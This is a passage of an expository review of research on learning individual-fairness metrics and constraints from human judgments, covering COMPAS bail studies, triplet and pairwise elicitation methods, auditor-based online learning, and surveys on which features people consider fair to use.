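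In a more realistic version, the arbiter can call a comparison too close to decide and can give slightly inaccurate numbers. The algorithm then treats people at nearly the same distance from r as one group, so the number of numerical questions no longer grows with the number of people, but the estimates can be too high by up to four times the arbiter's margin of error. These results are mathematical proofs, so they don't show whether a real person could act as the arbiter.

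### Ratings from twenty former jurors

*An Empirical Study on Learning Fairness Metrics for COMPAS Data* (Wang, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues, 2019) used judgments from real people. The researchers recruited 29 Americans online who said they had served on a jury, then dropped the nine who failed an attention check or finished in under 45 minutes. Each of the remaining 20 saw the demographics and criminal history of 200 defendants from the COMPAS data. For each defendant, they rated how likely the person was to commit another crime within two years on a five-point scale, decided whether to grant bail, and said how confident they were in that decision.

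Nobody judged how similar two defendants were. Wang and colleagues inferred similarity from the ratings, on the assumption that people's judgments reflect a fairness metric. They argue that this is practical because institutions already have records of individual judgments but rarely have comparisons. They then tried three existing methods, all of which learn a Mahalanobis distance:

- LMNN (Large Margin Nearest Neighbor) places defendants with the same rating close together and keeps others out of their neighborhood.
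- MMC (Mahalanobis Metric for Clustering) pushes defendants with different ratings apart while keeping pairs with equal ratings close.
- LSML (Least Squared-residual Metric Learning) uses triplets, so that a defendant with a rating of 2 should be closer to one with a 3 than to one with a 5.

LMNN and MMC ignore the order of the ratings and treat a 2 as no closer to a 3 than to a 5, which the researchers acknowledge loses information. As baselines, they used the Euclidean distance and a distance that uses the precision matrix to adjust for correlations between features. Neither baseline uses the ratings.

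The researchers trained each method on 140 defendants and tested it on the other 60, repeating this ten times. When they predicted each test defendant's rating from the five nearest neighbors, the learned metrics did only slightly better than the baselines. In a second test, which counted how many triplets each metric put in the wrong order, the learned metrics did significantly better.

The paper tabulates errors only for a further test of LSML, which used the COMPAS tool's own risk scores instead of human ratings. Guessing would get 50% of the triplets wrong. The Euclidean distance got 40% wrong, and the learned metric got 38% or 39% wrong. When the scores in each triplet were further apart, the biggest improvement was from 35% to 30%. The reported variation was around ±3 to ±6 percentage points, so the advantage is fairly uncertain, although Wang and colleagues call the margin large.

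A bigger problem is that predicting crime isn't the same as judging whom a court should treat alike. Participants earned ten cents for every bail decision that matched what the defendant later did and lost ten cents for every one that didn't. This encouraged them to use any feature they thought predictive, including race, whether or not they considered it fair. They also didn't always make the same bail decision for defendants they rated equally risky. On average, they granted bail to 18.9% of the defendants they rated extremely likely to reoffend. One participant granted it to 76.5% of that group, while at least one other granted it to none.

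So the experiment gives some evidence that a Mahalanobis distance can capture how people rate risk, but hardly any that it captures their sense of fairness. Wang and colleagues were surprised that the three methods predicted ratings about equally well, and they suggest studying how the methods' performance depends on how consistent the ratings are.

### Noisy answers about three people

Olson, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalizing Individual Fairness via Gradient Descent and Bradley-Terry Models*, use triplet queries alone and allow for mistakes. They assume a Mahalanobis distance and a Bradley-Terry response model in which

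P(i is closer to k than to j) = 1 / (1 + exp(−[d²(i, j) − d²(i, k)])).

Suppose a respondent's matrix gives a weight of 1 to prior convictions and 0.09 to age in decades. Person i has two convictions and is 30 years old, written as (2, 3). Person j is (3, 3) and person k is (2, 5). The squared distance from i to j is 1 × 1² = 1, and from i to k it is 0.09 × 2² = 0.36. The probability that the respondent judges i closer to k is therefore 1/(1 + exp(−0.64)), or about 0.65. The other 35% of the time, the respondent picks j, even though k is closer under the respondent's own metric.

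Even one such answer can be evidence against some matrices. If both weights were 1, the squared distances would be 1 and 4, and the respondent would choose k only 5% of the time. Choosing k is therefore about 14 times as probable with weights of 1 and 0.09 as with both weights equal to 1.

One triplet isn't enough to determine the weights. If people choose k 65.5% of the time, the difference in squared distance must be 0.64, so the weight on convictions minus four times the weight on age is 0.64. Many pairs of weights satisfy this. Suppose a second triplet replaces j with (4, 3), who has two more convictions than i. If people then choose k 97.4% of the time, four times the weight on convictions minus four times the weight on age is 3.64. Only a weight of 1 on convictions and 0.09 on age fits both results. Finding the off-diagonal entry would take another triplet, with someone who differs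 from i in both features.

These calculations depend on how often people make mistakes. Suppose a second respondent has the same idea of similarity but pays less attention, and so chooses k less often in both triplets. The method will infer smaller weights and hence smaller distances. With the same exchange rate L, a model trained on this metric would have to treat people more equally. Triplets can show who is closer to whom, but someone must still decide how large a difference in treatment each distance allows, and Ilvento's numerical questions are one way to find out.

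The algorithm of Olson and colleagues searches for the matrix K that makes all the answers most probable. It writes K as AAᵀ, where A has one column for each score on which the metric compares people, and minimizes the average of −log P(observed answer). This function isn't convex (bowl-shaped), so a search from an arbitrary starting point might not reach the right matrix quickly, and the algorithm therefore has two stages.

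The first stage uses a spectral method to find a good starting point. For each person i, the algorithm treats the answers as a tournament among the other people, in which the person respondents judged farther from i wins each match. It simulates a random walk that tends to move toward the winners, and calculates how often the walk visits each person in the long run. The logarithms of these frequencies approximate the squared distances from i, up to a constant that the algorithm then removes. An eigenvector calculation then finds the few combinations of features that best account for the distances.

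The second stage is gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts A by a small amount in the direction that makes the observed answers more probable. Olson and colleagues prove that the function is well behaved near the true matrix, so a search that starts there converges quickly. After T steps with n people, the error in the matrix is at most a constant times

e^(−T) + 1/n.

The first term shrinks as the search continues, and the second shrinks as the number of people grows. The proof assumes that K has low rank and that the number of features is fixed or grows very slowly compared with n. Features must not have too many extreme values, and distances must not all be nearly equal. The researchers must also ask about each possible triplet with the same probability, which must not depend on the number of people.

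The assumption about triplets requires many answers. Halving the second term takes twice as many people but about eight times as many answers, because the number of triplets grows with the cube of n. The low-rank assumption is easier to defend. Ilvento, who suggests something similar, doubts that anyone can compare two college applications line by line from memory, and thinks an arbiter probably judges students on a few qualities such as talent and work ethic.

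Olson and colleagues tested the algorithm on simulated answers, not human ones. For each dataset of 120 people with 20 features, they generated a random matrix of rank 3 and used it to simulate answers to half of all possible triplets. That is about 840,000 answers, which would take one person more than a year of full-time work at ten seconds each. Some datasets were entirely artificial, while others used the features of real people, such as credit card customers in Taiwan. The estimates quickly approached the true matrix in every case. This confirms that the algorithm works when answers follow the model, but it can't show whether people's answers follow it.

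The researchers then trained neural networks to be fair under the estimated metric and checked them under the true one. They measured how much a network's error grew when they replaced a person with a similar person for whom the network did worse. The results under the two metrics differed by less than 1% in the five main datasets and by 6.2% in an additional dataset on crime in US communities. The comparison included no network trained with a deliberately wrong metric, so we can't tell how much of this agreement is due to the quality of the estimate.

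The two metrics agreed less under the original definition of individual fairness, which depends on the worst ratio of difference in treatment to distance. For the credit card data, that ratio was 2.47 under the estimated metric and 0.95 under the true one, a harmless error because the network was fairer than it appeared. But in one artificial dataset, the ratio was 13.6 under the estimated metric and 26.1 under the true one, so an auditor would have thought the network almost twice as fair as it was. Olson and colleagues explain that a maximum over all pairs is unstable, especially when some distances are tiny. This instability is a good reason to report another measure alongside the worst ratio, but not to replace it, since individual fairness is most supposed to protect people who are nearly identical.

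### Does similarity behave like a distance?

A distance is symmetric, meaning i is as far from j as j is from i. Researchers could test whether people's judgments fit a symmetric distance by asking three triplet queries about the same three people. If a respondent judges i more like j than k, j more like k than i, and k more like i than j, no symmetric distance fits, because i and j would have to be both the closest pair and the farthest apart. Reversing all three answers gives a contradiction too, so someone who answered at random would contradict themselves 25% of the time. A rate near 25% would be a clear warning that the answers may be no more consistent than random ones.

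The triangle inequality is harder to test. Suppose a loan officer thinks applicants A and B are alike because both are self-employed, and B and C are alike because both missed one payment, but sees nothing in common between A and C. The distances might be 0.1, 0.1 and 0.9, which violates the inequality. Only numerical answers can reveal this violation. Triplet queries only rank distances, and any ranking can be produced by distances between 1 and 2, which always satisfy the inequality.

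Ilvento observes in a footnote that individual fairness doesn't strictly need the triangle inequality, but Ilvento's method does. With A as the representative, it would estimate the distance between B and C as 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, although the officer considers them almost the same. The method would then permit a model to treat B and C very differently, which the method was designed to prevent.

A partial remedy is to lower the distance between A and C from 0.9 to 0.2. This imposes no new restriction on the model, because a model that keeps A within ten points of B, and B within ten points of C, must already keep A within twenty points of C. But finding every distance that can be lowered this way requires many more numerical answers than Ilvento's method collects.

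A Mahalanobis distance makes the stronger assumption that a given difference in a feature matters equally at every point on its scale. The step from no convictions to one then counts the same as the step from ten to eleven, though many people would think the first conviction matters far more. A developer can deal with this by using a different scale for convictions, but only if they suspect the problem.

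The response model has a related weakness when people are very different. Suppose i has two convictions, j has ten and k has twelve, and all three are the same age. The squared distances from i are 64 and 100, so under the model a respondent would wrongly choose k as more similar to i less than once in a quadrillion answers. A real respondent might see both as very different from i and choose almost at random. Such answers could distort the weights considerably.

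Some researchers avoid these assumptions by asking only which pairs of people a model must treat alike, or which of its decisions are unfair. They don't have to assume that people have a distance measure in mind, but this means giving up on learning one that would apply to everyone.

### Finding an unbiased arbiter

Ilvento leaves the choice of arbiters to philosophy, policy and society, and asks whether historically disadvantaged groups should choose some of them, or whether potential arbiters should have to pass a test for bias. Any such test requires first deciding what counts as bias.

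Arbiters without explicit bias can also have unconscious bias. Hiding race and gender wouldn't fully solve this, since other details can reveal them and some fair judgments depend on them. Ilvento suggests asking arbiters whether a sensitive feature should affect a particular comparison. If they say no, other arbiters can make the same comparison with that feature hidden or changed, and a different answer would suggest that the feature had an influence. This could expose biases that arbiters would reject, but not those they all share and consider reasonable.

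If an unbiased arbiter doesn't exist, a panel might be the next best thing, but its members will disagree. Ilvento would worry about a panel that never disagreed. She recommends discussing serious disagreements, which at least concern specific people instead of abstract principles. For small disagreements, she proposes using the smallest distance any arbiter gives, so that the model respects every arbiter's limits.

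This can fail badly when disagreements are larger. Suppose one arbiter thinks age is irrelevant to bail and another thinks convictions are irrelevant. The first requires the same treatment for a 30-year-old and a 50-year-old who both have two convictions, and the second requires the same treatment for that 50-year-old and another with seven. A model that satisfies both must treat the 30-year-old with two convictions like the 50-year-old with seven. By similar steps, it must give every defendant the same chance of release, even though each arbiter has a sensible metric and wanted to distinguish between some defendants.

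## Training a model on pairs that must be treated alike

Jung and colleagues ask people about pairs of individuals and use the answers directly as constraints when training a model. They do not try to infer a metric, a set of weights or any other rule to explain the answers.

### Four possible answers

Each participant sees two people, A and B, and chooses one of four answers:

- A fair model must treat A and B the same.
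- It must treat A at least as well as B.
- It must treat B at least as well as A.
- It may treat them differently without any constraint.

The second and third answers go beyond individual fairness, which can only require that two people be treated similarly. Jung and colleagues give an example from tennis. After an umpire penalized Serena Williams for a verbal exchange at the 2018 US Open, the player James Blake tweeted that he had said worse without a penalty. He was complaining that Williams should have been treated at least as well as he was, which is what the second answer expresses.

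People can say how A should be treated compared with B, but not whether A should get a loan. The researchers chose this format because they see fairness as equal treatment and leave correctness to the learning algorithm. They cite the philosopher Sidney Morgenbesser, who reportedly said that the police had treated him unjustly but not unfairly during a campus protest, since they hit him without provocation but did the same to everyone else. Similarly, a model that detained every defendant would satisfy any set of answers. Only the goal of accuracy rules out such a model, and in bail decisions, accuracy means predicting recorded arrests.

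The answers don't have to fit a metric, and participants may contradict themselves or each other. If someone wants A to do at least as well as B, B at least as well as C, and C at least as well as A, a model can satisfy all three requests by giving A, B and C the same probability. But if a model gives A the same probability as B, and B the same probability as C, it also gives A the same probability as C, even if nobody asked for that.

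### The training problem

The model is a random mixture of classifiers, so each person i has a probability pᵢ of getting the favorable decision. If a participant thinks person j should be treated at least as well as person i, the constraint is pᵢ ≤ pⱼ. If the participant thinks the two should be treated the same, the constraint applies in both directions. The weight wᵢⱼ is the share of participants whose judgments imply pᵢ ≤ pⱼ.

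Satisfying every constraint exactly could make the model useless, so Jung and colleagues allow some violations. They look for the mixture with the fewest errors that meets two conditions:

pᵢ − pⱼ ≤ γ + αᵢⱼ for every ordered pair

Σ wᵢⱼαᵢⱼ / |A| ≤ η

The first tolerance, γ, is the largest gap that doesn't count as a violation. The excess beyond γ is αᵢⱼ, which can't be negative. The second tolerance, η, limits the average weighted excess over all |A| ordered pairs that the participants judged.

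Suppose participants judge Williams, Blake and John McEnroe, which makes six ordered pairs. Half think Williams should be treated at least as well as Blake, and 70% think she should be treated at least as well as McEnroe. There are no other constraints. An umpire lets Williams off 50% of the time, Blake 80% and McEnroe 90%. With γ = 0, the average is

(0.5 × 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.4) / 6 = 0.0717,

which breaks a limit of η = 0.07. If γ were 0.1, the two gaps would count as only 0.2 and 0.3, the average would be 0.052, and the umpire would pass.

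A limit of 0.07 is less strict than it sounds, because the umpire could meet it by letting Williams off 51% of the time, still 39 points less often than McEnroe. The average also includes pairs on which nobody wanted a constraint. If participants had judged six more such pairs, the average would have halved and the umpire would have passed without treating Williams any better. A value of η therefore means little unless we also know which pairs people judged. Setting η to zero solves this problem, but then the weights no longer matter, and a constraint that only one participant wanted is enforced as strictly as one that everyone wanted.

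### Solving it as a game

Jung and colleagues solve the problem by simulating a game between two players. One, the enforcer, sets a penalty for violating each constraint and another for exceeding the average limit. The other, the learner, then picks the classifier with the lowest total of errors and penalties. After each round, the enforcer raises the penalties on violated constraints relative to the others. The final model is an equal mixture of the classifiers from all rounds.

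Suppose the data contain 100 loan applicants, so each mistake adds 0.01 to the learner's loss. Bob repaid and Alice didn't, but participants think Alice should do at least as well as Bob. Without penalties, the learner would approve Bob and refuse Alice. A penalty of 0.02 on this constraint adds 0.02 to the loss for approving Bob and subtracts 0.02 from the loss for approving Alice. The loss is now lower for refusing Bob (0.01) than for approving him (0.02), and lower for approving Alice (−0.01) than for refusing her (0). The learner will now approve Alice and refuse Bob if it can find a classifier that does so. The enforcer can then ease the penalty, and over many rounds the mixture approaches the best compromise.

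This design lets developers use existing software, because the learner's task in each round is an ordinary classification problem with a different cost for each person. The researchers prove that the mixture's error comes within 2ν of the best possible after

T = ((2C_λ√(ln n) + C_τ) / ν)²

rounds, where n is the number of people and C_λ and C_τ are caps on the total penalties. The constraints may be violated by an extra (1 + 2ν)/C, where C is the relevant cap. For 5,829 people, caps of 20 and ν = 0.05, the formula gives about 7.6 million rounds. In the experiment, 1,000 rounds were enough. The proof also assumes that the learner finds the best classifier every time, whereas the experiment used a heuristic with no such guarantee.

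### Pairs that nobody judged

People can judge only a tiny share of all possible pairs. Jung and colleagues prove that if the judged pairs are a random sample, the average violation on them will probably be close to the average over the whole population. For example, if the average violation is 0.03 on the judged pairs and the margin of error is 0.02, the average over random pairs of new people is probably at most 0.05. The population average includes violations of constraints that participants would have stated if asked.

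The guarantee covers only the average. If a minority makes up 1% of the population, only about 2% of random pairs include one of its members. A model could violate every constraint on those pairs as badly as possible and add no more than 0.02 to the average.

The guarantee also requires enormous samples. For a linear classifier with nine features and a margin of error of 0.1, the published formula requires several billion people and more than a hundred million judged pairs. Worst-case bounds are usually far too pessimistic, so a developer might need much less data in practice, but the theorem doesn't show how much less.

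### Forty-three students judge defendants

The researchers tried their method on 43 undergraduates, who each judged 50 random pairs from the COMPAS data. In the published example, one defendant is a 25-year-old white man with six prior offenses and the other is a 29-year-old Black man with ten. Participants also saw each defendant's sex, juvenile record and current charge's severity, but not whether the person later reoffended.

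Participants could only say whether a model should treat the two defendants equally, and were not offered all four answers. The abstract of an earlier version by Jung and colleagues mentions only equal treatment, so the researchers may have added the other options after the study. We don't know how people would use them.

Jung and colleagues trained separate models for each participant, with η = 0 and various values of γ. Without fairness constraints, the best model was wrong about 32% of the time. For some participants, accuracy fell almost in proportion as γ became stricter, which is the worst possible case. For others, unfairness could be greatly reduced with only a small loss of accuracy.

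Participants who stated more constraints tended to get less accurate models, with a correlation of 0.69 at γ = 0.3. But even among those who stated about 16 constraints, error rates varied by nearly eight percentage points. The researchers compare this with a full range of 32% to 50%, which makes the variation look smaller than it is. Predicting that nobody will reoffend satisfies every constraint and has an error rate of 46%, the share of defendants who reoffended. At γ = 0.3, a model can satisfy any set of constraints by using the most accurate classifier 30% of the time and predicting no reoffending otherwise, which gives an error rate of about 42%. Eight points is therefore most of the ten-point range, from 32% to 42%, that a perfect algorithm would produce.

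These differences probably depend on the developer's choice of model as well as on the participants' views. The researchers conclude that the nature of the constraints matters, and they were surprised that error had a weaker correlation (0.49) with the number of constraints between people with different outcomes, since those constraints should directly force mistakes. But they used a linear classifier, which can't make exceptions for individual defendants. To treat two defendants alike, it has to change how it weighs their features, and this affects everyone else. A model flexible enough to make exceptions could satisfy 50 constraints by changing at most 50 of its 5,829 predictions, which would raise its error by less than one percentage point.

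A flexible model doesn't solve the problem, though, because it could satisfy the judgments about 50 pairs without treating everyone else consistently with them. The generalization theorem therefore applies only to models of limited flexibility.

The researchers also pooled all 1,432 constraints, an average of 33 per participant. They set γ to zero and varied η, which let the algorithm select which constraints to violate. It could match the unconstrained model's error rate once they allowed an average violation of about 25%. They interpret this to mean that roughly a quarter of the constraints caused all the difficulty.

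That is plausible if the model satisfied most constraints fully and violated the rest completely, but an average of 25% could also come from smaller violations of many constraints. We would also need a baseline, since any classifier treats many random pairs alike. If the interpretation is correct, a developer could take the few constraints that are hard to satisfy back to the participants and ask whether they really meant them.

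Enforcing participants' judgments more strictly tended to narrow the gap in false positive rates between Black and white defendants, but the link was much weaker for other racial groups. The researchers measured everything on the training data, so the experiment doesn't test whether the judgments generalize. It couldn't test consistency well either, because a participant who sees 50 random pairs from 5,829 defendants rarely sees the same defendant twice. Jung and colleagues call the findings preliminary. They stress that the students were not stakeholders in COMPAS and suggest asking inmates, who are stakeholders, in future.

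### Graphs of equally deserving people

*Operationalizing Individual Fairness with Pairwise Fair Representations* uses similar judgments earlier in the process. It records them in a fairness graph, which joins two people with a line if they are judged equally deserving. An algorithm then replaces each person's features with a shorter list of numbers. It is designed to give similar numbers to people who are joined in the graph and to keep people with similar original features close together. Developers can apply the same conversion to new people and train any classifier on the result without collecting more judgments.

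The graph can also join people from groups that judges find hard to compare. Successful researchers in machine learning, for example, typically have more citations than successful researchers in programming languages. A judge can rank the researchers within each field, and the graph then joins those with the same rank across fields.

For the COMPAS data, the researchers did this with Black defendants and everyone else, but ranked them by the tool's own risk scores instead of asking people. A classifier trained on the converted data flagged the two groups at nearly the same rate. The graph required roughly this result, because a model that treats the riskiest tenth of each group alike, and does the same for every other tenth, must flag both groups at the same rate. By building the graph this way, the researchers had in effect chosen demographic parity, although they never named it as their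 criterion.

A second experiment, on violent crime, came closer to using human judgments. Its graph covered about 1,500 US communities and joined those with similar safety ratings from current and past residents. The classifier's predictions were 68% consistent across joined pairs when training used all the ratings, and 59% consistent when it used a tenth of them. A modest number of judgments may therefore be enough to achieve much of the consistency, but the residents were rating safety, not saying which communities deserved equal treatment.

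### Auditors who object to decisions

A developer can also put a model to use and let an auditor object to its decisions. *Online Learning with an Unknown Fairness Metric* (Gillen, Jung and colleagues, 2018) describes a regulator who "knows unfairness when he sees it" but can't state a metric for how far apart two people are. In each round, several people arrive and the algorithm sets a probability of choosing each one. The regulator then reports every pair whose probabilities differ by more than their distance under the unstated metric, without saying by how much.

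The algorithm has to make good decisions while it learns what the regulator will accept. It would learn fastest by acting on a metric from the middle of those still possible, because each objection would then rule out a large share of them. Acting on whichever remaining metric allows the highest reward would bring better immediate results, but an objection may then rule out very little. Gillen and colleagues give an algorithm that balances the two aims. After T rounds, the total reward lost compared with the best fair policy grows roughly with √T, and the number of significant violations grows only with log T. Going from one million rounds to two million increases the bound on violations by about 5%.

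This result depends on strong assumptions. The regulator must judge by a Mahalanobis distance, the kind of weighted distance that most metric-learning methods assume, and must catch every violation. Expected rewards must also be a linear function of people's features.

Bechavod, Jung and Wu (2020) drop these requirements in *Metric-Free Individual Fairness in Online Learning*. Their auditor has to report only one unfair pair per round, if there is one. The distances behind the auditor's judgments don't have to satisfy the triangle inequality and can change from round to round. The method turns the problem into ordinary online classification, so developers can use existing algorithms.

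The weaker assumptions give a weaker guarantee, because violations and lost accuracy can both grow roughly with √T over T rounds. But if people arrive at random, the average of the models from all rounds will be approximately fair to almost all pairs. Apart from constants and the auditor's own tolerance, at most about 10% of pairs would exceed the permitted gap by more than ten percentage points after 10,000 rounds. This is more informative than a limit on the average violation, but both protect small minorities poorly.

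In *Individually Fair Learning with One-Sided Feedback*, Bechavod and Roth (2022) replace the single auditor with a panel whose members may disagree, and consider lenders who never learn whether rejected applicants would have repaid. These are all mathematical results, so they don't show whether a person could reliably spot unfair pairs round after round. In practice, the auditor can also object only after the algorithm has made a decision, which may already have harmed someone.

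### Doing without a stated rule

The main advantage of these methods is that participants don't have to choose from a list of criteria. A participant who thinks the police watch Black neighborhoods too closely can say that a Black defendant with ten prior offenses should be treated like a white defendant with six. None of the usual group metrics expresses that view. The participant also doesn't need to understand error rates or quantify how much policing distorts the records.

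The disadvantage is that nobody can see the principle behind the answers. Another participant might give the same answer because both men face felony charges, or because both have long records. The reason doesn't matter for this pair, but participants with different reasons might disagree about a pair with different charges or shorter records. Training would then produce whatever treatment of that pair made the model most accurate.

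This also makes the model harder to challenge. If a court announced that age doesn't count, a young defendant could argue that it should. A defendant facing a model trained on 1,432 judgments about other people has no such rule to dispute. The defendant could understand and object to any single judgment, but would have no practical way to find out which ones affected the decision.

An auditor can still use the judgments to check another model that makes predictions for the same people, and a developer can use them to train a new type of model. The judgments are harder to apply to a different population. Judgments about defendants in Florida don't directly constrain a model for another state, and they don't help at all with loan applicants. The developer would have to collect new judgments or infer a rule from the old ones, and Jung's method was designed to avoid inferring a rule.

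In *Elicited Adaptation*, Shah (2026) used a more explicit standard. For each of two groups of defendants, Black and white, Shah asked ten annotators which pairs from the COMPAS data were similar, and fitted a metric to the answers. Then 60 other people judged how large a gap in risk scores was acceptable between similar defendants. By one measure, the typical limit was 3.9 percentage points among Black respondents and 6.3 among white respondents, though the evidence for a real difference between the groups was weak. Jung and colleagues leave the choice of limit to the developer, who has to set γ.

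With both parts of the standard written down, Shah can calculate how far a model's scores must move when the standard changes. Suppose two similar people have scores of 0 and 0.4, and a new community allows a gap of only 0.1. Moving the scores to 0.15 and 0.25 meets the new limit and keeps the larger of the two changes as small as possible.

A model can meet a written standard and still lead to different decisions for similar people. In one of Shah's tests, pulling all scores toward 0.5 until the gaps were a tenth of their original size eliminated every observed violation but changed no decisions, because no score crossed the threshold of 0.5. Scores of 0.49 and 0.51 for two similar defendants would meet the standard, but a court that detained everyone above 0.5 would jail only one of them. Jung's constraints would not allow this, because they apply to the probability of the decision itself.

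A developer could combine the two approaches by training on the pairwise judgments and separately fitting a simple rule to them. The rule would not affect the model, so mistakes in it would do less harm. Participants could still read it, say whether it matched what they meant, and reconsider any answers that didn't fit.

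## Finding which features people treat as relevant

Judgments about pairs of defendants don't show people's reasons, but researchers can look for those reasons by studying people's views on features, the pieces of information a model uses. They can ask people directly whether a bail tool should be allowed to use school grades, or infer how much grades matter from people's choices between defendants, though the results sometimes differ.

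### Ten inputs to a bail tool

The COMPAS questionnaire covers much more than a defendant's criminal record. It includes questions about whether there is much crime in the defendant's neighborhood and whether a hungry person has a right to steal. In *Human Perceptions of Fairness in Algorithmic Decision Making* (2018), Grgić-Hlača, Gummadi and colleagues surveyed 576 Americans about ten kinds of information from this questionnaire. Of the respondents, 196 were experienced workers on Mechanical Turk, and 380 came from a panel that roughly matched the US population in gender, education and political leaning.

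Participants read that judges in Broward County were using a computer program to help decide who gets bail. They rated how strongly they agreed that it was fair to use each input, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). The table gives the Mechanical Turk workers' ratings, with 1 to 3 counted as "unfair".

| Input | Example question | Average rating | Rated unfair by |
|---|---|---|---|
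| Current charges | Is the charge a misdemeanor or a felony? | 6.38 | 3% |
| Own criminal history | How often have you violated parole? | 6.37 | 3% |
| Substance abuse | Did you use hard drugs as a juvenile? | 4.84 | 24% |
| Stability of work and housing | How often do you have trouble paying bills? | 4.49 | 29% |
| Personality | Can you "sweet talk" people? | 3.87 | 44% |
| Criminal attitudes | Does a hungry person have a right to steal? | 3.63 | 51% |
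| Neighborhood safety | Is there much crime in your neighborhood? | 3.14 | 64% |
| Criminal history of family and friends | How many of your friends have been arrested? | 2.78 | 67% |
| Social life and free time | Do you often feel left out? | 2.70 | 70% |
| Education and school behavior | What were your high school grades? | 2.70 | 71% |

For half of the ten inputs, a majority of people judged their use unfair, although the majority was tiny for criminal attitudes. None of the ten is a trait that discrimination law protects, such as race or gender, so a developer who checked only for protected traits would miss all of these objections. The panel ranked the inputs in a similar order but agreed less about each one.

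### Eight possible reasons

Grgić-Hlača and colleagues drew on law and philosophy to propose eight properties that might make an input seem fair or unfair:

- Reliability: someone can assess the information reliably.
- Relevance: the information is relevant for making this decision.
- Privacy: the information is private.
- Volition: a person can change it by making a choice.
- Causing the outcome: it can cause a person to breach bail.
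- Causing a vicious cycle: using it can trap people. If courts jail people for having friends with criminal records, more people will have such friends.
- Causing disparity: using it can harm groups that the law protects.
- Being caused by group membership: belonging to such a group can bring it about.

In a pilot survey, people explained their fairness ratings by choosing from this list. They chose relevance in 74% of their responses and "other" in less than 3%. In the main survey, every participant rated each input's fairness and all eight of its properties. The researchers then trained a logistic regression classifier to predict from the property ratings whether a person would call an input unfair. They used the same weights for everyone and did not include which input the person was rating. The classifier's predictions were correct 88% of the time for the Mechanical Turk workers and 87%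 for the panel.

Those figures exceed a demanding baseline. Guessing the majority's view of each input would have been right about 72% of the time among the Mechanical Turk workers, so the property ratings help explain why individuals differ. Relevance had by far the strongest effect. With each extra point of relevance, the odds that a person called the input fair rose by a factor of 2.47, compared with 1.29 for causing the outcome, 1.27 for reliability and 1.18 for volition. Privacy and vicious cycles lowered the odds slightly. The two properties that concern protected groups had no significant effect, perhaps because participants agreed little about which inputs had them.

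### Do people disagree about facts or about values?

Because one set of weights predicts most people's judgments, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues conclude that people must weigh the properties in much the same way and disagree mainly about which inputs have them. Two people who argue about using neighborhood safety might really disagree about whether living among criminals makes someone more likely to breach bail. This conclusion is optimistic because researchers could study that question with data, and better data might bring people closer together on fairness. A review of public attitudes, *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025), still repeats this account of why people disagree.

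The main difficulty is that each person gave both ratings in the same survey. Someone who dislikes the use of school grades may call them irrelevant, unreliable and private for that reason. The classifier would then predict the fairness judgment from ratings that the judgment had caused.

The researchers tried to rule this out by asking another group about the properties without mentioning fairness. That group's ratings had almost the same distribution as the ratings in the main survey, which shows only that the overall mix of answers didn't change. Suppose half of the other group rate an input's relevance as 2 and half rate it as 6, regardless of whether they consider the input fair. In the main survey, suppose everyone who calls the input fair rates its relevance as 6 and everyone who calls it unfair rates it as 2. If equal numbers call it fair and unfair, the two distributions are identical,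 but the relevance ratings in the main survey predict the fairness judgments perfectly. Collecting the property ratings and the fairness judgments from each person weeks apart would be a better check.

Relevance is also ambiguous. A person who says that a brother's arrest isn't relevant to a bail decision may be making a factual claim, that it doesn't predict anything, or a normative one, that a court shouldn't consider it. In *The Role of Accuracy in Algorithmic Process Fairness Across Multiple Domains*, Albach (2021) repeated the survey for bail and five other kinds of decisions, with 2,157 participants across all versions and pilots. The ambiguity matters a great deal because, in most cases, relevance alone predicted fairness judgments better than the other seven properties combined. This was also true of the 2018 data.

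Albach then ran a version that replaced relevance with the more specific statement that using the information would make decisions more accurate. This property was still the best predictor in most cases, which suggests that many people had understood "relevant" to mean "useful for prediction". But in every domain except hospital care, the full set of eight properties predicted fairness less well than before. Albach concludes that some of the original participants may have treated "relevant" as a synonym for "fair", in which case their disagreements about relevance were disagreements about fairness.

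Relevance dominates the other properties, which also weakens the argument that people share a moral outlook. If one property largely determines people's judgments, a single classifier can be accurate even when people disagree sharply about the other properties. One person might care a lot about privacy and another not at all, and the classifier would still be right about most of their judgments.

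An experiment that changed people's beliefs would be more convincing. Albach describes earlier work in which Grgić-Hlača's team told people that a feature made predictions more accurate, and people then considered it fairer to use. So beliefs about facts seem to influence fairness judgments. We still don't know how much people would disagree if they all accepted the same facts, and some of these facts would be hard to establish, such as whether poor grades cause people to breach bail or merely accompany something else that does.

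### Politics, experience and other decisions

Albach's other domains were child protection, hospital care, insurance, loans and unemployment aid. A classifier trained on one domain was right about 79% to 82% of the time in the other five, so people seem to connect the properties with fairness in similar ways across different decisions. People agreed about particular features mainly in lending, where many features, such as income and credit history, obviously relate to repayment.

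Demographic characteristics had little effect on people's ratings. Of more than 4,500 possible links, Albach found 21 to be statistically significant. But most participants were white, and the pooled results can hide differences between groups. When Albach excluded white participants from the hospital data, the belief that a feature causes the outcome predicted fairness ratings better than the belief that it increases accuracy. When Albach excluded men from the insurance data, the belief about accuracy no longer predicted fairness ratings clearly better than the other beliefs did.

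A follow-up on bail found a larger effect of politics. Grgić-Hlača, Weller and colleagues (2022), in *Dimensions of Diversity in Human Perceptions of Algorithmic Fairness*, asked 329 Americans about eight features. People considered the current charge and the adult record largely fair to use, juvenile records less so, and race, gender and age unfair. The average fairness rating rose by 0.24 points with each step on a five-point scale from "very liberal" to "very conservative", or about one point between the extremes.

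People of different political leanings ranked the features in nearly the same order, so they disagreed mostly about where in that order features become unfair to use. In the researchers' model, a very liberal respondent with otherwise baseline characteristics rates the use of juvenile misdemeanors at 3.4, which is slightly unfair, while a very conservative one rates it at 5.0, which is slightly fair. A developer who needs a list of permitted features would therefore get a different list from each respondent.

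The roughly 48 participants who had attended a bail hearing rated the use of juvenile felonies 0.8 points lower than others did, and the use of juvenile misdemeanors 0.7 points lower. This group is small and may include defendants, relatives and lawyers. Still, the difference is a good reason not to rely on survey-takers who know bail only from a paragraph of instructions. The researchers recommend that the bodies overseeing such algorithms include people with direct experience.

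### Circumstance, desert and utility

A developer with a list of acceptable features still doesn't know how much each one should count, or what a fair outcome would be. In *A Human-in-the-loop Framework*, Yaghini, Krause and Heidari (2021) try to learn both from people's answers. They use a family of criteria based on equality of opportunity, an idea from political philosophy that is broader than the error-rate criterion of the same name. Under this idea, outcomes may differ because of what people deserve, but not because of circumstances that shouldn't count.

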